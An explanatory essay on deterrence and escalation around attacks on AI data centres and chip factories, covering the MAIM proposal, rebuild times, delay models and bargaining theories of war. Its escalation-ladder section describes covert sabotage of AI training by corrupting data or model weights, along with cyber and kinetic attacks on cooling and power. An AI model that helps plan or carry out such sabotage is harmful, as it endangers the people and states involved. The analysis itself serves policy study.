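# Do threatened or actual strikes on AI computing capacity deter a rival or provoke escalation?

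## What is a strike on AI compute meant to achieve?

A strike on AI compute is an attack on the chips, data centres, power supply or cooling that a state or its companies use to train and run AI systems. Attackers may use missiles, bombs, drones, cyberattacks or covert sabotage. The best-known proposal on the subject, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from March 2025, holds that great powers can deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. But a state at war can also bomb a data centre to weaken an enemy's armed forces, or threaten one simply because it is expensive. In 2026, attackers struck data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia.

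### Why advanced AI depends on large, fixed sites

Developers train an advanced AI model by running a single huge calculation on thousands of chips, often for months. The chips constantly pass results to one another, which is easier when they are close together, so companies put as many as they can on one site. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the AI industry, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the largest site, the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware as of November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

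Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Nobody can hide a building of that size. Epoch AI finds the sites through permits, company statements and satellite images, and sometimes works out a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. An intelligence service can presumably do at least as much.

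However, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and centres below about 100 megawatts are harder to find. A large site may also run many jobs at once, so finding it does not reveal whether anyone is training a frontier model there. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across scattered machines will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier.

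### Why a rival's lead might seem worth attacking

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a government might attack a rival's AI computing site. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) The paper argues that if a rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", a position from which it could impose its will on everyone else. For example, AI might weaken a nuclear power's ability to strike back by locating its nuclear submarines, pinpointing its mobile missile launchers or making a missile shield that works.

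The speed at which AI could advance adds to the fear. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. A state that started out a few months behind could fall years behind in that time, so it might conclude that it has to act early or not at all. The leading state could promise not to exploit its advantage, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it had that advantage, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

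This thinking has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It remains conjecture that AI would confer power on the scale they describe, and they write mostly about what *could* happen. But a frightened government may not wait for proof. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, concludes that deterrence fails as often because an aggressor is paranoid and desperate as because it is opportunistic.

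### Deterrence, compellence and prevention

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something they might want to do. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, a state might protect its data centres with air defences so good that a rival sees no point in firing missiles at them. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain, as when a state warns that it will bomb the ports of anyone who bombs its data centres. *What Deters and Why* reports the view of some classic theorists that denial is more persuasive. A rival can see defences but has to guess whether the other side would really retaliate, and carrying out a punishment risks further escalation, which is a rise in the intensity, range of targets or geographical scope of the conflict.

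A threat to wreck a rival's AI project has features of both denial and punishment. Its aim is denial, since it is meant to convince the rival that the project will never be finished. But carrying it out means attacking foreign soil. Much as with punishment, the rival therefore has to guess whether the threatener intends to follow through, and an attack invites retaliation.

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that make an adversary act, in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. For example, a state compels a rival when it cuts the power to the rival's data centre and keeps it off until the rival abandons a training run. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits, leaving the first move to its rival. A state that compels must usually move first and keep up the pressure until the rival gives way, so it needs a form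 of pressure it can bear for that long. It must also set a deadline that gives the rival enough time to comply, but not so much that the rival has no need to. Finally, it must make clear how much compliance is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear by itself, but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

The distinction between deterrence and compellence matters for AI because the leading developers are already at work. The demand "Do not build a data centre above a certain size" is deterrent while nobody has one, but it becomes compellence, with all the complications Schelling described, when made to a state whose companies already operate such sites. Much of what people call deterrence in this debate is partly compellence, depending on the threatening state's red line, meaning the act or capability that would trigger its response.

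Strikes also differ in what prompts them. A state launches a preventive strike because it expects its rival to be stronger later. For example, it might bomb a half-built data centre because it fears the systems that will run there in three years. In a pre-emptive strike, the state believes an attack is imminent, and might bomb a data centre because it thinks the rival is about to launch a crippling cyberattack from it. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words, but the action they describe is mostly preventive.

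### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion. If the conflict goes no further, that state loses its project rather than its population.

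They call this the default regime. Because sabotage is relatively easy and defence is hard, they think the standoff needs only a shared recognition of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations. It is less clear how firmly they believe the regime already exists. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers, in the executive summary that states are approaching such a dynamic, and in an appendix that it "may soon exist". In that appendix they also deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

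Their escalation ladder runs from spying to something close to general war:

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' internal messages, breaks into staff devices and learns what to target |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to corrupt training data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so that training yields a disappointing result |
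| Overt cyberattack | Disables chip cooling or nearby power plants, or deletes code, in a way the victim can see |
| Kinetic attack | Strikes data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres on a large scale, or threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. But this preference assumes that sabotage will keep working. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if developers made their projects very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend on missiles alone. The ladder also leaves little room for a limited strike that hits a few AI targets and stops short of general war. It places a kinetic attack on one or two sites one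 step below broader hostilities, and counts a campaign against many sites as part of those hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the target could not easily protect itself. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground might take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is also a hard engineering problem, and the owner would struggle to add chips later. Hackers and disloyal staff would remain a danger, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction. These obstacles make protection slow and expensive rather than impossible, so the argument is weaker if a state is rich and patient enough.

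Default or not, they say the regime needs upkeep, and they ask for several measures:

- States should make their escalation ladders clear to one another, so that each side knows what the others are prepared to do and does not mistake a cyberattack for the opening of a war.
- They should place large AI data centres in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack does not put cities in the crossfire.
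- They should open their projects to some form of inspection, so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that merely serves consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect code on site and report only whether it complies, without giving away secrets.
- They should agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defences to keep both sides vulnerable.
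- They should improve their means of cyberattack, so that they need not resort to bombs, and stop the smuggling of AI chips to rogue regimes and extremists.

Transparency probably matters most here. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats MAIM as one version of a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, argues that the regime's stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it. Placing datacenters in remote areas would spare lives if an attack came, but it may also make a strike easier for a leader to order because it would kill few people.

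Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards verification, and eventually towards slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence with shared benefits. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, but they see delay as useful because they expect states to use the time for diplomacy.

### Three purposes of an attack

One reason to strike a data centre, which comes from MAIM, is to stop or slow the AI programme that depends on it. The natural targets are the sites used to train the most capable models. The measure of success is the setback, meaning how long the strike delays the rival in reaching a given capability. An attacker with this aim is thinking about the coming years and may well strike in peacetime.

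In wartime, an attacker may strike data centres simply to weaken the enemy while the fighting lasts. Armed forces can use them to process intelligence, organise supplies and keep communications running, so a few weeks of lost service may be enough. The enemy's position in the AI race matters little for this purpose, and an ordinary commercial site that hosts a defence ministry's systems can be a more valuable target than a giant one that is training next year's model.

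The third purpose is to hold the data centre hostage. For example, a state might warn its neighbour that it will destroy the neighbour's new data centres if the neighbour lets a foreign air force use its bases. This is deterrence by punishment, and *What Deters and Why* observes that such retaliation may be unrelated to the act it punishes. The data centre only has to be costly, hard to defend and at least partly intact. A state that has already destroyed it must find something else to threaten. Schelling illustrates this with a film scene in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is, until his mate laughs at him because a dead man cannot tell. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the reverse at the top of their escalation ladder, where a state threatens assets unrelated to AI in order to restrain an AI project.

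A single attack may serve more than one of these purposes, and the victim has to guess which. A government that loses its largest training site in a war over territory could conclude that the enemy wants to shut it out of AI permanently, and respond to that perceived aim. *What Deters and Why* warns that steps one side takes to deter can provoke the other, because an action means only what its target takes it to mean.

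Confusing the purposes also leads to misreading the evidence. Even if a threat against data centres keeps a neighbour out of a war, the same threat might not make a great power give up a programme it thinks its survival depends on. Similarly, a failed attempt to weaken an army does not show that MAIM would fail. Analysts need to sort the strikes of 2026 by purpose before counting them as tests of MAIM.

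### Buying time

A strike normally delays a programme without ending it, which is a problem for MAIM's purpose. Bombs destroy chips and buildings, but most of the researchers survive with their knowledge, as do any copies of their models stored elsewhere. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, so a rival that still has money and can still get chips can rebuild.

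The attacker must therefore decide whether what it could do with the time gained is worth the risk of war, while the target must decide whether the time it could lose is reason enough to hold back now. If the delay would be short, the threat is weak and an attack gains too little to justify the risk. A longer delay makes the threat stronger, but it also gives the target more reason to retaliate or strike first.

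## How long would a strike delay a rival that can rebuild?

A rival can recover from a strike well before it has rebuilt what it lost. Suppose an attack destroys a data centre that takes two years to replace. If the rival's other new data centres add ten times the lost capacity during those two years, it may reach its next goal only a few months late. The length of the delay depends mainly on the share of capacity destroyed, the supply of new chips and the amount of computing the goal requires.

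### What the rival has to replace

Chips are the most expensive loss. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of data-centre economics, cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre. Buyers also have to wait for it. LongYield (2026), an investor newsletter and so only a rough guide, put the wait for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 36 to 52 weeks in May. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, was still short of capacity in September, including for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

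A government might shorten the wait by giving its own programme priority for new chips. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips by switching a quarter of the smartphone production on one advanced process to AI. Those chips would still need memory, which is also scarce.

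Power equipment can take longer to replace than chips. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and its users, take more than two years on average to reach North American buyers and sometimes five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Power Magazine cites a mid-2025 industry survey that found an average of 128 weeks, and pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a spare from another site may not fit. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more. Smaller ones arrive sooner, and American developers can typically obtain some form of on-site power within one to two years.

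Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre in the United States takes 18 months from announcement to first operation if it generates its own power, and 30 months if it waits for a grid connection. Averaged across the two power options, their estimate is 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These estimates include installing the cooling, so developers can evidently get cooling equipment in that time, unless they order it long in advance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow another year to reach full capacity. OpenAI had the first phase of its site at Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. A rival that rebuilds on its old site already has the land, and perhaps the permits and grid connection.

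Most of this work can proceed in parallel, so the slowest item sets the rebuild time. If the building and its power supply survive, the chips take longest, up to a year at current lead times. If the rival has also lost large transformers or turbines, power equipment probably takes longest, at two years or more, unless the rival has spares or can make do with smaller generators. These lead times assume orders of ordinary size. If a country lost half its chips at once, its wait would depend on how many chips the factories could make, rather than on suppliers' quoted delivery dates.

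The rival may also lose part of a training run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they keep a recent copy elsewhere, they lose only the work done since. But they cannot continue until they find another suitable cluster, and there may be few for a frontier model.

### What survives

After a strike, the rival still has its algorithms, its backed-up models and most of its staff, so it needs no time to replace these. It can also run its existing models on other data centres, where they can keep earning money and helping with research.

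Chips owned by others may matter even more, because a developer that loses a site can try to rent them. Epoch AI notes that the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI compute, and estimates that five large cloud companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. *Sold Out*, a newsletter article from July 2026, reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for access to 110,000 Nvidia chips. Little of this capacity is idle, though, so the developer must outbid the current users, or its government must displace them.

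Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute and its leading developer uses 20. A strike destroys half of all the compute, leaving the country with 50 units and the developer with 10. If the government then gives 40 of the 50 to the developer, the developer will have twice as much as before the attack, while everyone else's share will have fallen from 80 units to 10. The developer may struggle to use scattered chips for a single large training run, but it can use them for experiments and to run AI research assistants. It can also get them long before anyone could build a new site.

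### From lost capacity to lost time

A simple model shows how losing chips translates into delay. The rival's computing capacity is 1 today and grows exponentially at rate g, so after t years it is e^(gt). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.916 a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the rival's goal requires K times today's capacity, it gets there after (ln K)/g years without a strike.

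Let f be the fraction of the rival's computing capacity that a strike permanently destroys. The rival's recovery then depends on the supply of new chips.

Growth may be proportional to what survives, perhaps because the rival pays for new chips with the revenue from its old ones. Capacity after the strike is then (1 − f)e^(gt), and it reaches K after (ln K − ln(1 − f))/g years. Subtracting the time the rival would have needed anyway leaves

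setback = −ln(1 − f)/g.

If the strike destroys half the capacity, the setback is 0.693/0.916 years, or about nine months, which is the time capacity takes to double. The setback does not depend on K, so the rival reaches every later goal about nine months late.

New chips may instead arrive exactly as planned before the strike, because the rival has already ordered them and can still pay. Its capacity is then e^(gt) − f. It never replaces the destroyed chips, but it receives everything else it was going to receive. It reaches its goal when e^(gt) equals K + f, which gives

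setback = ln(1 + f/K)/g.

Losing half its capacity now would delay the rival by 5.3 months if its goal needs only today's capacity (K = 1), and by 1.5 months if the goal needs four times as much (K = 4). The delay is shorter for the larger goal because the loss stays the same size while total capacity grows. Even destroying every chip the rival has would delay a goal with K = 1 by only nine months.

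| Share of capacity destroyed | Growth proportional to what survives | Chips arrive as planned, K = 1 | Chips arrive as planned, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 90% | 30.2 months | 8.4 months | 2.7 months |

If no new chips arrive, capacity stays at 1 − f. The rival can then reach a goal that needs more capacity than that only if supply resumes or better algorithms reduce the computing required.

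A partial cut in supply falls between these extremes. If the rival receives only a fraction s of its planned deliveries, its capacity is 1 − f + s(e^(gt) − 1), and the setback for a goal with K of at least 1 becomes

setback = [ln(1 + (K − 1 + f)/s) − ln K]/g.

With a quarter of the planned deliveries and half the capacity destroyed, the setback is about 14 months for K = 1 and 17 months for K = 4. The more ambitious goal now has the longer delay because it depends more on future chips. The cut in deliveries alone would delay that goal by 15 months, and the strike adds only two more.

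The nine-month figure changes little across the 90% confidence interval in Pilz and colleagues, which runs from 2.4-fold to 2.7-fold growth a year and gives a delay of 8.4 to 9.5 months. They measured individual supercomputers, while a government cares about its total capacity. However, Epoch AI finds that the AI capacity added worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth slowed to a doubling every year, a rival that lost half its capacity would be set back 12 months.

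The assumptions matter more than the decimals:

- The setback may be zero if the goal needs no more than the surviving capacity. The rival just has to reassign its chips.
- Better algorithms shorten the delay. If they halved the computing needed for the goal every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the nine months would fall to about five. On the other hand, researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a strike would also slow this kind of progress.
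- Total capacity can be the wrong thing to count. If a training run needs one very large site and the rival has only one, destroying it removes all the *suitable* capacity. The setback then lasts until another such site is ready, which could take much longer than the formulas suggest.

### Dispersal, burial and stockpiles

A rival can prepare for a strike by spreading its chips over more sites, so that an attack destroys a smaller share of its capacity. Losing any one site would already be a modest setback for a large country, though not for the company that owns it. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the New Carlisle campus had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. The world total had already passed 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A country that lost a twentieth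 of its capacity would be set back by about three weeks if its capacity grew in proportion to what survived.

Dispersal makes large training runs harder, but companies may spread out their computing anyway, for reasons unrelated to war. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts of power in 2030 if past trends continued, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power shortages to push companies towards training across several sites.

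Burying data centres also reduces the share an attacker can destroy, but it may add more delay than it prevents. If it takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, the 24-month American average becomes six to ten years. A state that buried all its new data centres would therefore delay itself far more than losing half its capacity would. Burying a small reserve for the most important work seems more sensible. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced or underground sites and air defences may not protect reliably against sustained drone attacks or the loss of outside power.

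Stockpiles speed up recovery but do not prevent damage. Spare chips are an expensive stockpile because they earn nothing in a warehouse and quickly become outdated. In Pilz and colleagues' data, performance per chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year. Spare transformers make more sense because they cost much less than the computing equipment they supply, take years to replace, and become outdated far more slowly than chips. But the owner has to choose spares that suit its sites.

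### Foreign capacity and export controls

Data centres abroad can keep a programme going after an attack on its home territory, but they also give the host government leverage. Brookings warns that host states could use this leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the sites. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College suggest in a Modern War Institute article that, in a regional war, China could use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to data centres in Johor, Malaysia, without attacking Malaysia. They also argue that being inside a large country gives a data centre some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. A state that moves most of its compute abroad may therefore make its programme easier to interrupt.

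A state can lengthen its rival's setback without destroying anything more by using export controls to restrict the supply of replacement chips. This puts China in a much worse position than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expect 1–2% in 2026. China could build new power stations and data halls quickly, but it might have trouble getting enough chips to fill them.

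Controls can lengthen the setback even if they block only some deliveries. In the example above, a quarter of the planned deliveries still got through, and the setback for K = 1 rose from about 5 months to 14. Smuggling, renting computing capacity abroad and domestic production would all reduce the setback. Controls already in force before the strike should not be counted again, because the rival's expected growth already accounts for them.

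### Why chip factories are a different target

An attack on a data centre destroys chips the rival already has, while an attack on a chip factory prevents it from getting more. Suppose the supply of chips stops for T years and then resumes where its old schedule left off. If the rival's data centres are intact, it reaches any goal that needs more than today's capacity T years late. If it has also lost a fraction f of that capacity, the delay is T + ln(1 + f/K)/g, where K is the capacity the goal needs as a multiple of today's and g is the exponential rate at which capacity grows per year.

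T could be several years. C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, says a new plant takes two to three years to build and another year or two to expand production, according to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*. Even three years is longer than any setback in the table. Plants elsewhere would reduce the effect. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) says TSMC plans to begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona plant in the second half of 2027 and at Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. Some chips would also still be on their way to customers, because suppliers usually sell finished AI chips weeks or months after making the main parts, according to Epoch AI.

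But destroying a factory does not affect chips already in use. If the rival already has all the capacity it needs, the strike causes no delay. An attacker who wants the longest delay must therefore strike before the rival has installed enough chips for its goal, which is probably before anyone has good evidence of how dangerous the rival's AI will be.

TSMC's factories also make chips for phones and for AI companies around the world, so their loss would hurt the rival's allies, neutral states and quite possibly the attacker. The most important plants are in Taiwan, so a state that struck them to delay an American programme would be attacking Taiwan rather than the United States. The loss of a data centre would mostly hurt its owner and users.

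### How hard would it be to deny a great power AI?

One simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute, published on an internet forum, reaches conclusions close to those of the simple model. Its author combined a forecast of compute growth with a model in which software improves faster as developers get more computing power. The main results concern the delay to superintelligence:

- Destroying 50–90% of a country's present compute makes little difference, because so much new capacity arrives afterwards.
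- Attacks on chip production cause a peak delay almost ten times as long, but lose much of their effect once the rival has installed most of the chips it needs.
- No attack on compute in the final year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The author's rough range for strikes in general is one to five years.
- A delay of several years requires attacks on dozens of sites.

The author also tested what happens if the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After an attack on chip production alone, the developer could even have more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

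These numbers rest on some assumptions that favor the rival. The simulation assumes that the rival keeps building at the planned rate whatever the cost, although the author concedes that strikes would probably scare off private investors. If they did, and the government did not replace their money, growth would depend more on what survived and the setback would be longer. The simulation also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If algorithms improve more slowly, the rival needs more chips to reach the same capability, and destroying them delays the rival longer.

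The estimate of one to five years is therefore uncertain in both directions, and a delay near the upper end would require attacking more than a few data centres. An attacker who hits only the largest sites should expect a delay of weeks or months if the rival can redirect other chips and keep receiving new ones. The main exception is a rival that needs one site and has no substitute nearly finished.

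## When is a strike that only delays worth the risk of war?

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can leave it alone, delay it with a limited strike, or fight a larger war to end it. If the limited strike would gain only months or a few years, the attacker has to weigh that time against its likely losses from the strike and the risk that it leads to the larger war. But fighting leaves both sides worse off, so it isn't obvious why they wouldn't make a deal instead.

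### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Political scientists often describe war as a failure of bargaining. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to the risks and losses of fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields a yearly income. Each has an even chance of winning the whole territory in a war, but the war would permanently cut the income by a tenth. Fighting then gives each side an expected 45% of today's income, half of the 90% that survives. Both would do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 45%.

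States can miss such a deal because each knows things the other doesn't. A has reason to exaggerate its strength, so B may think A is bluffing and offer too little. But Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that some wars begin after much of the uncertainty has gone. Britain grew more confident during 1939 that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, and this made war more likely. Better intelligence about a rival's AI programme could similarly give a government more reason to attack.

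Powell explains such wars as commitment problems. Suppose A and B divide an income each year, war would destroy 10% of it, and A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% next year. From then on, A can insist on 72% of the income, since it could expect that much from fighting (80% of the remaining 90%), leaving B with 28%. If B fights now, it can expect 45%. Even if A gave B all of this year's income, that wouldn't make up for B's smaller share in later years if B cares enough about the future. A would rather promise B 45% every year than fight now, but B attacks because it knows A could break that promise next year.

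In Powell's account, a sufficiently patient B attacks if

Δ(1 − c) > c,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and c is the share of the income that war destroys. With c = 0.1, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a much larger shift, since they think the winner of an AI race might be able to disarm its rivals.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. If a state's chance of winning is more than 11 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its enemy does, no split of the territory is safe, because whoever waits gives that advantage to the other. Two AI powers with exposed data centres could be in this position if the first attack also weakened the victim's ability to hit back.

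Rivals might try to agree on limits to AI compute, but compute is a source of future power, so a side that gives ground on it would lose some of that power. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which such concessions don't lead to war as long as each one changes the military balance only slightly. War becomes possible if a single concession changes the balance sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. If AI capabilities jump at some threshold, letting a rival make the last expansion of compute before that threshold could be such a concession.

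Even a large shift in power doesn't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

These models also don't fully fit a strike on AI compute. In Powell's example, war settles the dispute permanently because the winner takes the territory and eliminates the loser. After a strike that only delays, B would face the same stronger A a little later. The commitment problem explains why B might want a preventive war, but it doesn't show that a delay is worth having.

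### Putting a value on time

Suppose the rival will succeed in T years, and the attacker will then lose d a year for ever. The loss can be in money, security or anything else, provided the costs of fighting use the same unit. The attacker discounts the future at rate r, so a loss t years from now counts only e^(−rt) times as much as a loss today. A strike postpones the rival's success by D years, which is the setback. The attacker avoids the losses between T and T + D, so

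gain = d(e^(−rT) − e^(−r(T+D)))/r.

Let d = 10, r = 0.05 and T = 1. A limited strike costs 10, and a larger war would end the programme permanently. The attacker's best choice depends on the setback and on the cost of war:

| Setback from a limited strike | Gain | Gain minus cost of strike | Best choice if war costs 170 | Best choice if war costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 4.7 | −5.3 | War | Do nothing |
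| 3 years | 26.5 | 16.5 | War | Limited strike |
| 5 years | 42.1 | 32.1 | Limited strike | Limited strike |

Permanently ending the programme is worth 190 to the attacker, so a war that costs 170 leaves it 20 better off. The attacker prefers a limited strike to this war only if the strike would delay the programme by more than about three and a half years, so it would choose war over a three-year delay but not over a five-year one. If war costs 200, it is never worth starting, and a limited strike is worthwhile if it delays the programme by more than about 13 months.

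Quick rebuilding can make either peace or general war more likely. A limited strike is pointless if the rival can recover in six months. The attacker must then choose between general war and leaving the rival alone, and it may choose war if it considers the likely losses acceptable. Spare transformers and scattered data centres may therefore protect a nuclear power, because war with it would be extremely destructive, but expose a weak state to invasion.

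The case for war is weaker, though, if a failed war wouldn't delay the programme at all. A war that costs 170 must then have at least an 89% chance of ending the programme (170/190) to be better than doing nothing. Few governments could be that sure, since a defeated country's researchers might resume the work in secret or abroad.

The limited strike could also start a war nobody wanted. Suppose its cost of 10 covers everything except this danger, and that a war would cost the attacker another 200 without delaying the rival any further. A strike that gains three years is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 8% (16.5/200), and one that gains five years only if the chance is below about 16%. An attack on only the largest sites would probably gain just weeks or months, so in this example it would not be worthwhile even with no risk of war.

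Powell notes that a state may also prefer war if it would otherwise have to pay for deterrence indefinitely. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or "some form of dictatorial government". A limited strike does little to reduce such costs, because the attacker has to keep watching the rival and stay ready to strike again.

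### Acting on incomplete evidence

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows what the rival is building and when it will be ready. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) covers the case where the attacker is uncertain. In its model, a state gains power by choosing to invest in its armed forces, rather than through economic growth that would have happened anyway. If its adversary can observe this choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the new capability before its adversary finds out. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

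The investment also takes time to change a state's chance of winning. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva calls this lag the model's key innovation, because it gives the adversary time to attack.

AI data centres meet only part of the condition for peace, because a rival can see the building but not what its chips are doing. If an attack would only delay the project, the threat of attack is also weaker than in Debs and Monteiro's model, and the side building the data centre might go ahead even though its rival can see it.

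The delay model gives an idea of how much evidence an attacker would want. Suppose a strike on a harmless site results in a net loss of 10. If a strike would delay a dangerous site by three years, it is worthwhile when the attacker thinks there is more than a 38% (10/26.5) chance that the site is dangerous. For a five-year delay, the threshold falls to 24%. An attacker with weapons that cause longer delays therefore needs less evidence, and is more likely to bomb a site that posed no threat.

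*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how long a state should watch a nuclear programme before attacking. The programme passes through two stages before it produces a weapon, and the watching state only sometimes receives a signal of the current stage. If no deal is in place, the state attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the second stage. It may also attack after a long enough period without a signal, because the programme could have advanced unnoticed.

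For example, suppose that in each period a first-stage programme has a 10% chance of advancing to the second stage, and a second-stage programme has a 20% chance of producing a weapon. If a watcher last knew the programme to be in the first stage, Bas and Coe's formula puts the chance that it is now in the second at 8% after one period without news, 26% after five and 36% after ten. The chance never exceeds 44%, because Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once, so a long wait without one is some evidence that the programme is still in the first stage.

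A watcher willing to attack once its suspicion reached 30% would do so after seven silent periods, while silence alone would never lead one that required 50% to attack. But if a programme is at least as likely to advance in a given period as an advanced programme is to finish, the watcher's suspicion rises towards certainty.

Luck therefore strongly affects the outcome. A programme may advance quickly without the watcher noticing, or the watcher may attack one that has made little progress. Bas and Coe find that such chance events can produce surprise proliferation, crises and "mistaken" preventive wars, even though both states behave rationally.

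Whether an attacker should also wait in the case of AI depends on the target. If new chips keep arriving as planned, destroying half the rival's chips delays the rival longer when it already has nearly enough for its goal. The attacker therefore gains more time by waiting, as long as it can still destroy the same share. An attack on chip factories, however, has to come early.

Waiting to strike is also riskier with AI than Bas and Coe's two stages might suggest. A state that waits would have to recognise the last stage when it came, and a training run about to produce a dangerous model may look much like any other from outside.

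### When the danger is shared

Developers of advanced AI may not hold back by themselves even if it is very dangerous, so a rival may still have reason to consider a strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) supports this with a model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The model covers the decision to deploy, and neither state can attack the other.

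In the simplest version, the first state to deploy takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of that prize, π the probability that the AI is safe, R the cost of a catastrophe to each state and I the cost of deployment. The expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)R − I

follower: −(1 − π)R.

A catastrophe hurts both states equally, so its cost doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. A state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose V = 100, π = 0.5, I = 10 and a catastrophe costs R = 300. The leader expects to lose 110 and the follower 150, so each state would rather deploy first. If a catastrophe costs 600 instead, the expected losses rise to 260 and 300, and deploying first is still better by 40.

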